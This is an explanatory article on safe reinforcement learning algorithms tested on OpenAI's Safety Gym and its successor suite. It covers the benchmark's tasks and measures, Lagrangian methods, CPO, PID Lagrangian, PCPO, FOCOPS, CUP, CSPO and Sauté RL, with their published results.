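# Safe reinforcement learning algorithms tested on OpenAI's Safety Gym since 2019

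## What does Safety Gym test, and how did the first algorithms do on it?

Safety Gym is a suite of simulated robot tasks for studying how a learning system can do a job while keeping unsafe behaviour below a set level. OpenAI released it in November 2019 with a paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its errors do no harm in a simulator, but a robot arm that learns on a factory floor can hit someone before it has learned not to. Researchers call this the safe exploration problem. Before 2019 they tested their methods on different tasks with different scoring, so it was hard to tell which methods worked best.

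### One task: PointGoal1

The simplest of the constrained tasks is PointGoal1. Point is a small robot on a flat floor, with one motor for turning and another for driving forwards and backwards. It has to reach a green circle, which the simulator moves somewhere new each time the robot gets there, until the episode ends after 1,000 time steps. The floor also has hazards, which are circles the robot can drive across with no physical effect. The *Goal* page in the documentation for Safety-Gymnasium, the suite's maintained successor, lists eight hazards and one vase for this task. At this level, the robot can bump into the vase without penalty.

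At each step, the agent receives an observation but no map. The observation combines readings from the robot's motion sensors with a coarse simulated lidar, which gives 16 numbers for each kind of object to show roughly where the nearby ones are. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a tutorial chapter on the basic concepts, defines a policy as the rule that turns an observation into an action. Here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

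At each step, the robot receives a small reward for progress toward the goal, $r_t = (D_{\text{last}} - D_{\text{now}})\beta$, where $D_{\text{last}}$ and $D_{\text{now}}$ are its distances to the goal before and after the step and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. It receives a larger bonus on arrival. The return is the total reward over an episode. A separate cost signal is 1 at every step the robot spends in a hazard and 0 otherwise. Hazards often lie between the robot and the goal, so the shortest route earns the most reward but also incurs cost.

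### The constrained problem

Ray and colleagues scored agents on the following problem:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with network weights $\theta$, $\tau$ is an episode that the policy produces, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, and $d$ is the cost limit, which the designer chooses. The goal is to maximize average return while keeping the average cost per episode at or below $d$. This kind of problem is called a constrained Markov decision process.

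The limit applies to an average over episodes, so a single episode can far exceed it. With $d = 25$, an agent that spends 100 steps in hazards in one episode out of four, and none in the other three, is within the limit.

Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for unsafe behavior can make training sensitive to the penalty's size. OpenAI's release post, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and sets it too low, the car earns more by driving recklessly. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a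 safe zone. The robot violated the safety constraint heavily with a penalty weight of 1, and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

A constraint still needs a cost function, and someone can get that wrong too. Critics say that using constraints only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost function. Ray and colleagues replied that costs, like rewards, can be learned from human feedback. They also conjectured that a rule like "do not strike a human" would transfer between jobs better than a reward for assembling a particular product. Their 2019 experiments do not settle the conjecture, because every cost in them is simple and hand-written.

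### The eighteen environments

The benchmark combines three robots (Point, Car and Doggo) with three tasks at two levels of difficulty. Car has two separately driven wheels, so even driving straight takes coordination. Doggo has four legs with three joint controls each, and must learn to walk before it can do any of the tasks.

| Task | The job | What incurs cost at level 1 | What incurs cost at level 2 |
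|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach a series of goal positions | Hazards | More hazards, and vases |
| Button | Press whichever button lights up | Hazards, gremlins, wrong buttons | More hazards and gremlins, wrong buttons |
| Push | Push a box to a series of goal positions | Hazards | More hazards, and pillars |

Vases are fragile blocks that the robot should not touch or move, pillars are rigid obstacles, and gremlins are objects that move by themselves. Every unsafe step has a cost of 1, regardless of what makes it unsafe or how many things the robot touches at once. Nine further environments, at level 0, have no unsafe elements, so researchers can check that an algorithm can learn the task before they add the constraint.

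The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot memorise one safe route and has to learn to steer around whatever its sensors detect.

Training on all 18 environments with several seeds (random starting points) takes a lot of computing. For researchers with less computing power, Ray and colleagues recommended a subset called SG6: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1, CarGoal1 and DoggoGoal1. It includes every robot, task and level at least once, but four of the six environments use Point, the easiest robot, and only one is at level 2.

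In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) wrote that Safety Gym can show whether a learning procedure is well designed but is no use for judging a system meant for deployment. He called its hazards "crude representations" of the ones that arise in robotics.

### Three measures

Two of the measures, average return and average cost per episode, describe the policy at the end of training. The third, the cost rate, is the total cost the agent incurred over the whole training run, divided by the total number of steps.

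The third measure, the cost rate, reflects the reason for building the suite. If an agent learns in the real world, accidents during training count as much as those afterwards, and a policy that ends up safe may have caused many accidents along the way. Ray and colleagues used a rate instead of a total so that runs of somewhat different lengths could be compared. They counted all cost, not only the part above the limit, because they reasoned that equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of $d = 25$, a run whose average episode met the limit has a cost rate of at most 0.025.

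The Safety Gym paper describes two weaknesses of cost rate. A run that swings between very safe and very unsafe policies can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and a dangerous start can have little effect on the cost rate of a very long run. Many later benchmark studies dropped the measure and compared only final return and final cost, according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024).

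Safety Gym ranks any agent that stays within the cost limit above any agent that exceeds it, regardless of return. Between two agents that stay within the limit and have trained for equally long, one ranks higher if it does better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other.

### The Lagrangian method

Most later work on the suite starts from one of two algorithms. The simpler one turns the constraint into an adjustable fine. The policy trains to maximise $J_R - \lambda J_C$, where $J_R$ is average return, $J_C$ is average episode cost, and $\lambda$ is the fine per unit of cost, known as the Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of episodes the algorithm changes the fine:

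$$\lambda \leftarrow \big(\lambda + K(J_C - d)\big)_+$$

$K$ is a step size, and the subscript plus sign means that a negative result becomes zero. Suppose $K = 0.01$ and the cost limit $d = 25$. If the last batch averaged a cost of 65 per episode, $\lambda$ rises by 0.4. If the next batch averages 15, $\lambda$ falls by 0.1. The penalty $\lambda$ settles only when the average cost equals the limit, or when $\lambda$ has dropped to zero because the agent stays within the limit without it.

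Ray and colleagues added this rule to two standard algorithms, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), to create TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian. Both original algorithms keep the policy from changing too much in one update.

The multiplier's weakness is that it responds to violations after they happen, so the policy can break the limit while $\lambda$ is still rising, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It can also overshoot and oscillate. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) tried to fix this in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

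### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a 2017 algorithm by Achiam and colleagues, aims to keep every policy during training within the cost limit, not just the final one. A new policy's cost is unknown until it has run, so CPO estimates it from data the current policy has already collected.

The first is the advantage, $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in that state and then follows $\pi$. A positive advantage means that the action has a higher expected return than the policy's average in that state. Replacing reward with cost gives a cost advantage, $A_C$.

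The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another: $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}[\log(p(a)/q(a))]$. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they become more different. Here the distributions are the action probabilities of the new and old policies.

At update $k$, CPO looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]$$

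$$\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\,s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]}{1-\gamma} \le d - J_C(\pi_k), \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta$$

The first line favours actions that did better than average. The cost condition requires the predicted change in cost, on the left, to be no larger than the limit minus the current policy's cost. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards and costs, so $J_C$ here is a discounted total. The prediction uses the states that the current policy visits, written $d^{\pi_k}$ (unrelated to the limit $d$), so it is good only if the new policy visits much the same states. The last condition is meant to make that likely by capping the average KL divergence at $\delta$. The policies within that cap form the trust region.

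For a neural network even this problem is too expensive to solve exactly. CPO replaces the objective and the cost condition with straight-line approximations in the weights:

$$\max_\theta\ g^\top(\theta-\theta_k) \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + b^\top(\theta-\theta_k) \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^\top H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is the current policy's cost minus the limit, and $H$ describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. CPO solves this problem, then shortens the step if the sampled estimates show a violation. If no step inside the trust region can satisfy the cost condition, it ignores reward for that update and only reduces cost. CPO also uses a multiplier, but it recomputes the multiplier at each update instead of carrying it over as the Lagrangian method does.

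Achiam and colleagues proved that one exact CPO update can exceed the cost limit by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. This bound is loose, at about 1,400 times $\epsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, so in practice the case for CPO rested on experiments, which looked good in 2017. On tasks such as running in a circle inside a safe zone, CPO brought cost almost straight to the limit and held it there, while a Lagrangian-type method with the same trust-region updates repeatedly over- and under-corrected.

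### The 2019 results

The order reversed on Safety Gym. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit to $d = 25$ in every environment and trained Point and Car agents for 10 million steps and Doggo agents for 100 million, with three seeds per environment. They divided each score by that of ordinary PPO, which trains on reward alone. A return of 1.0 therefore matches PPO's return. A violation of 1.0 means the final cost exceeded the limit by as much as PPO's did, and 0 means the agent kept to the limit.

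| Algorithm | Return, all 18 | Violation, all 18 | Cost rate, all 18 | Return, Point | Return, Car | Return, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 1.436 | 1.158 | 0.688 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.348 | 0.373 | 0.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.565 | 0.374 | 0.054 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 1.005 | 0.794 | 0.552 |

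CPO earned a respectable return, but it exceeded the safety limit by 59% as much as PPO did with no safety signal. The paper's ranking rule therefore places it below both Lagrangian methods. On Doggo, CPO did worse than plain PPO on both return and safety, with about half the return and a violation of 1.065.

This was an awkward finding for Joshua Achiam, who was the first author of the CPO paper and a co-author of the new one. The release post described Lagrangian methods as "surprisingly better than CPO". In his thesis, Achiam reported that CPO had held its predicted cost to the limit, so the prediction was probably at fault, because it did not match the real cost on these harder tasks. The 2017 version of CPO had also trained a predictor of coming failures and added its output to the cost. The 2019 version left this out, but that probably explains only a little of its worse result, because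 CPO had nearly met its limits in 2017 without the predictor too. CPO still falls short of near-perfect safety on the harder tasks of the successor suite, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) attributes part of the gap to rare cost signals and sampling noise, which affect other methods as well.

The Lagrangian methods kept close to the limit but earned two thirds to three quarters less return than PPO overall. The loss was larger where hazards were dense, with TRPO-Lagrangian scoring 0.509 on the level 1 environments and 0.153 on level 2. On Doggo, the Lagrangian methods earned almost no return. PPO and TRPO both taught the robot to walk when safety was not a constraint, but no algorithm taught it to walk safely.

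These early results don't settle how well either family performs. Ray and colleagues used only three seeds, and they tuned the settings by hand and warned that better ones might exist. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.565 on the SG6 subset and 0.331 on the full set. The Lagrangian methods have not always kept within the limit since then. When *SteinGate* (2026) tested both on tasks from the successor suite, they stayed above it.

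CPO earned return but exceeded the cost limit, and the Lagrangian methods stayed within the limit but gave up most of the return, so later algorithms still had to achieve high return within the limit. Ray and colleagues counted an algorithm as successful only if it improved both return and cost during training and its final policy met the limit. They doubted that standard model-free methods, which learn only from real steps and discard old experience, could reduce cost during training by much, because such an agent has to keep having accidents to learn from them. They expected more from methods with a memory or a learned model of the environment.

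## How do model-free methods keep average cost under the limit?

The simplest fix keeps the Lagrangian method and changes only the rule that sets the penalty multiplier $\lambda$. The ordinary rule adds up past violations, so $\lambda$ keeps rising until cost returns to the limit, and cost then falls below it. When Stooke and colleagues trained Doggo on DoggoButton1, cost and $\lambda$ oscillated throughout training, with $\lambda$ a quarter of a cycle behind. Badly tuned integral controllers, which respond only to accumulated error, oscillate in the same way.

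### PID Lagrangian

The usual cure in engineering is a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), which also responds to the current error and to how fast it is changing. PID Lagrangian applies this to the fine. After each batch of episodes it sets

$$\lambda = \big(K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)_+$$

- $\Delta = J_C - d$ is the current violation, which is negative when cost is below the limit.
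- $I$ is the running sum of $\Delta$, reset to zero whenever it would go negative.
- $\partial = (J_C - J_{C,\text{prev}})_+$ is the rise in cost since the last batch, or zero if cost fell.

The designer chooses the three gains $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$. Setting $K_P = K_D = 0$ gives back the ordinary method.

Suppose $d = 25$, the previous batch had a cost of 25, and $I$ starts at 0. Cost then rises to 45 and comes back down:

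| Average cost | $\Delta$ | $I$ | $\lambda$ with $K_I = 0.01$ only | $\lambda$ with $K_P = 0.05$ added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 45 | 20 | 30 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| 35 | 10 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 25 | 0 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 15 | −10 | 30 | 0.30 | 0 |

With the integral term alone, the fine is still at its peak when cost is back at 25, and it has barely dropped when cost reaches 15. Adding the proportional term makes the fine peak when cost does and disappear once cost is well below the limit. A derivative gain of $K_D = 0.05$ would add another 0.5 in the first two batches, while cost is rising, and nothing afterwards. The integral term is still needed because the proportional term is zero at the limit, and the agent usually needs some fine to stay there.

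Stooke and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect less oscillation. They took a simplified problem in continuous time: minimise $f(x)$ subject to $g(x) = 0$. Under the ordinary rule with step size $\alpha$, the parameters $x$ move like a weight on a spring:

$$\ddot{x} + A\dot{x} + \alpha\, g\,\nabla g = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g$$

The matrix $A$ acts like friction. A proportional term of strength $\beta$ adds $\beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^\top$ to $A$. This added matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it can add friction but cannot reduce it. The derivative term has a more complicated effect and can cause instability. This analysis doesn't prove anything about neural networks trained on noisy samples, and Stooke and colleagues left a more rigorous analysis to later work.

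They also divided the training objective, $J_R - \lambda J_C$, by $1 + \lambda$, because otherwise a large fine $\lambda$ also means a large and possibly destabilising change to the network. The division gives reward a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and cost a weight of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. At the peak fine of 1.30 in the table, the weights are about 43% and 57%. The division doesn't change which policy is best for a given $\lambda$. The Lagrangian baselines in their experiments used it too, so it can't explain the differences between the two methods.

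Those experiments used the controller with PPO and a policy network that had memory. The DoggoButton1 runs used cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. The integral-only version oscillated, and adding a proportional term with $K_P = 1$ damped the oscillations. At the limit of 200, a derivative term also removed the initial overshoot and slowed the approach to the limit.

Stooke and colleagues tested whether raising $K_I$ alone, which makes the ordinary multiplier move faster, could achieve the same effect. On DoggoGoal2 with a limit of 50, the oscillations shrank and eventually vanished, but return fell as well. They saw the reason on DoggoButton1, where setting $K_I = 0.1$ made the multiplier jump between its extremes from one update to the next, leaving few updates in which the agent could learn the task steadily.

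One plot compares final return with the violations summed over training, $\sum_k (J_{C,k} - d)_+$. Each point is one value of $K_I$, averaged over four runs. With a proportional term, DoggoGoal2 agents reached combinations of high return and low summed violations that agents without one didn't reach at any setting of $K_I$. The term also reduced summed violations on PointGoal1, CarButton1 and DoggoButton1 for values of $K_I$ below 0.1. These results are good evidence that the proportional term helps, and summed violations measure safety during learning, which final cost does not. The results are weaker evidence about why the 2019 Lagrangian agents failed on Doggo. The integral-only baseline also earned return on these Doggo tasks, under looser limits and with a different network, so the controller can't be the whole reason for the improvement.

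The gains need tuning, and the right values depend on the size of the reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 means the penalty must also be 10 times larger to have the same effect. To address this, Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient before applying $\lambda$. Agents on PointGoal1 then learned in nearly the same way with rewards at 0.1, 1 and 10 times their normal size.

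### PCPO

PCPO, FOCOPS and CUP start from the same problem that CPO poses at each update, which is to find the best policy near the current one whose predicted cost is within the limit, but each solves it differently. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduced PCPO, which first takes a plain TRPO step to improve reward inside the trust region, ignoring cost. It then projects the result onto the closest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. For example, suppose the limit is 25, the current policy has a cost of 24, and the reward step would raise the predicted cost to 28. The projection then adjusts the policy just enough to bring the predicted cost down to 25.

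With $g$, $b$, $c$ and $H$ as in CPO (the reward gradient, the cost gradient, the current excess over the limit and the curvature of the KL divergence), the whole update is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + s\,H^{-1}g - \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{s\,b^\top H^{-1} g + c}{b^\top L^{-1} b}\right) L^{-1} b, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1} g}}$$

The numerator of the fraction is the amount by which cost is predicted to exceed the limit after the reward step. If it is negative, the last term vanishes and only the TRPO step remains. $L$ equals $H$ when the projection measures distance by KL divergence, and the identity matrix when it measures distance between the weights. The same formula applies when the current policy is already over the limit, so PCPO does not need CPO's separate recovery step or its search for a shorter step.

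If the current policy is within the limit, a single exact PCPO update with the KL projection has the same bound on violation as CPO. If the policy is already over the limit, the $\delta$ in that bound becomes $\delta + c^2/(2b^\top H^{-1}b)$. The added term is roughly the KL distance back to the limit, so the guarantee weakens as the violation grows. Both bounds assume that the two steps are solved exactly. The formula above uses linear approximations of reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of KL divergence, and the bounds don't cover the resulting error.

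The PCPO paper reports about 3.5 times fewer constraint violations than earlier methods and about 15% more reward. Those averages come from four tasks outside Safety Gym: two robot tasks in MuJoCo, the physics simulator that Safety Gym also uses, and two traffic-management tasks with fairness constraints. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, later ran PCPO on the Goal and Button tasks of Safety-Gymnasium with a limit of 25. It earned high returns but never found a policy within the limit, much as CPO had failed in 2019. This is unsurprising because PCPO uses CPO's cost prediction to locate the limit it projects onto. Hazra and colleagues' own method, which they were comparing with PCPO, also often broke the limit on these tasks.

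### FOCOPS

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, blamed CPO's trouble on three sources of error: noisy samples, the straight-line and quadratic approximations, and the approximate inversion of $H$, a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the network. Their algorithm, FOCOPS, avoids the last two. It first forgets about the network and asks which policy would be best if any assignment of probabilities to actions were allowed. That problem has an exact answer:

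$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z(s)}\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a) - \nu A_C(s,a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a temperature that controls how sharply the new policy favours good actions, $\nu$ is the fine on cost, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $\lambda = 1.5$ and $\nu = 1$, an action with a reward advantage of 3 and no cost advantage becomes about 7.4 times as likely before normalisation. If the same action also has a cost advantage of 3 because it cuts through a hazard, the two advantages cancel and the factor is 1.

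No network can represent $\pi^*$ exactly, so FOCOPS trains the network by ordinary gradient descent to minimize its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. $Z(s)$ drops out of the gradient, so FOCOPS doesn't have to compute it, which would be impractical with continuous actions. FOCOPS skips any sampled state where the policy has already moved by more than $\delta$, and stops training early if the average movement exceeds $\delta$.

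CPO's bound on violation holds for $\pi^*$, provided that the current policy is within the limit and that $\lambda$ and $\nu$ have their optimal values. In practice Zhang and colleagues fixed $\lambda$ by trial and error and updated $\nu$ by a simpler rule:

$$\nu \leftarrow \big[\nu + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big]_{0}^{\nu_{\max}}$$

The brackets keep $\nu$ between 0 and a ceiling. Apart from the ceiling, this is the ordinary Lagrangian update, with the same lag. The exact derivative for $\nu$ also includes the predicted change in cost under $\pi^*$, but Zhang and colleagues set that term to zero, reasoning that the old and new policies are close. This removes the look-ahead that was CPO's main idea, and the network's imperfect fit to $\pi^*$ moves the algorithm further from the guarantee.

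FOCOPS did well in its own paper, which again had no Safety Gym task. Zhang and colleagues used six MuJoCo tasks in which a robot must move without going too fast, and two in which it must circle inside a safe zone. Over ten seeds, FOCOPS earned a higher return than CPO and both Lagrangian methods on seven of the eight tasks. On the Ant speed task, its return was 1,830 to CPO's 1,406, and both stayed within the limit. It went slightly over the limit on two of the speed tasks. It was also not very sensitive to its settings. Using other temperatures lowered performance by 7.4% on average, and removing the ceiling on $\nu$ lowered it by 0.3%. But speed is an easier cost to learn from than hazards, because it gives a signal at every step, while a Safety Gym robot may go a long time between hazards and has to find them with a coarse lidar.

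### CUP

CUP, short for Constrained Update Projection, combines PCPO's two steps with FOCOPS's reliance on plain gradient descent. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, first take a reward step with a penalty for moving far from the current policy. They then look for the policy closest to the result that satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \text{predicted change in cost} + \beta_k\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi)} \le d$$

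The last term on the left is a safety margin that grows with distance from the current policy, because the prediction is less reliable farther away. CUP does not need the straight-line approximations or the inverse of $H$.

Its theory also covers generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the standard way to estimate advantages from sampled data. GAE compares each step's outcome with what a value network predicted, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and adds up these differences over later steps:

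$$\hat A_t = \sum_{\ell=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\kappa)^{\ell}\,\delta_{t+\ell}$$

The factor $\kappa$, which most papers write as another $\lambda$, trades noise against bias. FOCOPS already used GAE in practice, but the earlier bounds applied only to exact advantages. The preprint, *CUP* by Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), claimed tighter bounds than CPO, PCPO and FOCOPS. The published version presents CPO's bound as the special case $\kappa = 0$.

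The published guarantee limits the violation after each update to a multiple of $\beta_k$, but the multiple grows with the number of possible states. A robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states, so the bound is infinite for any $\kappa$ above zero, and the experiments used $\kappa = 0.95$. The bound also tightens as $\beta_k$ shrinks, which is odd for a safety margin.

The practical version of CUP has the same weakness as FOCOPS. It enforces the projection through a multiplier, updated by $\nu \leftarrow (\nu + \eta(J_C - d))_+$, which is again a running sum of violations. When $\nu$ is zero, the projection doesn't change the reward step, no matter how high the predicted cost is.

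Unlike the other two papers, the CUP paper includes Safety Gym results. They are in an appendix and cover four tasks, with a limit of 25, ten seeds and 2.5 million steps of training. Each cell gives return, then cost:

| Task | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 21.3 / 39.0 | 19.2 / 28.2 | 16.2 / 21.8 | 12.5 / 34.7 | 23.7 / 24.7 |
| PointButton1 | 17.7 / 69.6 | 5.4 / 25.2 | 4.7 / 30.4 | 8.4 / 18.6 | 19.5 / 26.7 |
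| CarGoal1 | 33.0 / 30.5 | 17.8 / 23.0 | 19.9 / 29.6 | 17.7 / 25.5 | 27.4 / 30.8 |
| CarButton1 | 5.8 / 93.9 | 0.5 / 23.2 | 0.4 / 16.2 | 9.5 / 19.6 | 12.1 / 29.4 |

CUP had the highest return on three of the four tasks, but it exceeded the cost limit on three of the four. The excess was within the spread between runs on PointButton1 but larger than the spread on the two Car tasks. Among agents that stayed within the limit, CUP had the highest return on PointGoal1, FOCOPS on both Button tasks, and TRPO-Lagrangian on CarGoal1.

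Yang and colleagues describe these results more favourably than the table supports. They write that CUP earned a return of 21.27 within the cost limit on PointButton1, but the table shows a return of 19.52 and a cost above the limit. They also write that CPO's cost on CarGoal1 was higher than CUP's, when it was slightly lower. Even so, on the Button tasks CUP's cost was much closer to the limit than CPO's, and its return was higher.

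### CSPO

The most recent attempt to deal with the lag came in June 2026 from Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*. Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization keeps the ordinary multiplier, which still sums violations, and adds a second fine that acts at once:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{[g(\theta)]_+}{\|\nabla g(\theta_k)\|^2 + \varepsilon}$$

Here $g$ is the predicted cost minus the limit, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The extra penalty acts much like the proportional term in PID Lagrangian, except that the slope of the cost sets its gain. The correction is gentler where a small change in the network's weights moves cost a lot, to avoid overshooting, and stronger where cost barely responds. The formula comes from the smallest change in the weights that would bring cost back to the limit if cost varied linearly with them.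 The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation that the correction is meant to remove. With $\alpha = 0$ the method becomes PPO-Lagrangian.

Belouadah and colleagues trained agents on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks for 10 million steps, with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. CSPO's final cost was under the limit on all nine tasks, and on the four navigation tasks it also had the highest return of any method within the limit. They also measured recovery time, the number of epochs (20,000 steps, or 20 episodes, each) from the start of a violation until average cost was back within the limit.

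| Task | CSPO, return / cost | PPO-Lagrangian, return / cost | Recovery: CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID Lagrangian | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 21.5 | 9.3 |
| PointButton | 10.2 / 24.4 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 12.2 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 4.2 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 39.5 | 9.9 |
| CarButton | 0.7 / 23.4 | 0.5 / 25.8 | 4.5 | 11.8 | 12.3 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

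On PointGoal, a violation lasted about 62 episodes with CSPO and about 142 with PPO-Lagrangian. The slow recovery of FOCOPS and CUP fits the lag in their multipliers, but the comparison also put them at a disadvantage because their multipliers had a step size of 0.01, against 0.035 for CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian. CSPO's gains in return are smaller than its gains in recovery time. Outside navigation, FOCOPS beat CSPO on HalfCheetah, with a return of 2,871 to 2,008, and both stayed within the limit.

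PID Lagrangian did badly on navigation here. It held cost near 25 on PointGoal but earned a return of only 6.4, far less than the ordinary Lagrangian method. Stooke and colleagues had tuned their gains by hand for a different network, so the gains may not suit this set-up. CSPO also has a setting to tune, $\alpha$, which Belouadah and colleagues set to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion. An automatic schedule for $\alpha$ didn't consistently improve return.

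CSPO recovers quickly, but its violation counts are mixed: it had 66 on PointGoal, compared with 112 for PPO-Lagrangian, and 104 on PointButton, compared with 83. Belouadah and colleagues warn that the correction depends on an accurate cost gradient, which is harder to estimate when costs are rare.

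## What do cost budgets and learned models of the environment add?

PID Lagrangian, FOCOPS, CUP and the other methods above control average cost, so an agent can meet the limit and still have some very unsafe episodes. The agent also learns what is unsafe only through unsafe contacts, often over millions of steps in the environment itself. Sauté RL and SB-TRPO address the first problem by setting a safety standard for each episode. Other methods address the second by learning a model of the environment, so that the agent can do most of its trial and error in the model.

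### Sauté RL: a budget for each episode

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, gave the agent a safety budget that runs down during the episode. ("Sauté" is short for "safety augmented".) The remaining budget $z$ starts at 1, and each step subtracts that step's cost as a share of the limit:

$$z_0 = 1, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - \frac{c_t}{d}$$

The agent observes $z$ along with its sensor readings. It earns the normal reward while $z$ is zero or more. Once $z$ is negative, a large penalty $n$ replaces the reward:

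$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0\\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0\end{cases}$$

With $d = 25$, each unsafe step removes 0.04 from $z$. The 25th brings $z$ to 0, which is still allowed, and the 26th brings it to −0.04. The budget never recovers, so the penalty lasts until the episode ends. Unlike a limit on average cost, this method doesn't let safe episodes make up for an unsafe one.

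The agent needs $z$ in its observation because the best action depends on it. A robot with most of its budget left can clip the edge of a hazard and stay within budget, but one with $z = 0$ can't. Sootla and colleagues tested this on a double-pendulum balancing task. Without $z$ in the observation, the agent left much of its budget unused and performed worse. Without the penalty, it behaved like plain TRPO.

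The paper also gives a form for discounted costs, where a cost counts for less the later it comes:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t/d}{\gamma_c}$$

Dividing by the safety discount factor $\gamma_c$ restates the remaining budget in terms of the current step. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, $z$ grows by a factor of about 2.7 over 100 safe steps. Sootla and colleagues set $\gamma_c = 1$ in their experiments, which reduces the update to the simpler rule.

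All of this changes only the environment, so it works with almost any learning algorithm. Sootla and colleagues applied it to three model-free algorithms (PPO, TRPO and SAC) and two model-based ones.

In the paper's subtitle, "almost surely safe" means safe with probability 1. If the penalty for going over budget is infinite, any chance of doing so makes the expected penalty infinite. So if an optimal policy exists whose expected penalty is finite, it must stay within budget with probability 1. Sootla and colleagues also proved that as a finite penalty grows, the best achievable result approaches that of the infinite-penalty problem. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a closed and bounded set of actions, and transition probabilities that vary continuously with the state and action.

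The guarantee holds only for an exactly optimal policy under an infinite penalty. A trained network is not exactly optimal, and its penalty is finite, so a small risk of exceeding the budget can be worth taking. Raising the penalty helps only up to a point. On the double pendulum, penalties up to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but some of these episodes returned at penalties of 10,000 and above, probably for numerical reasons.

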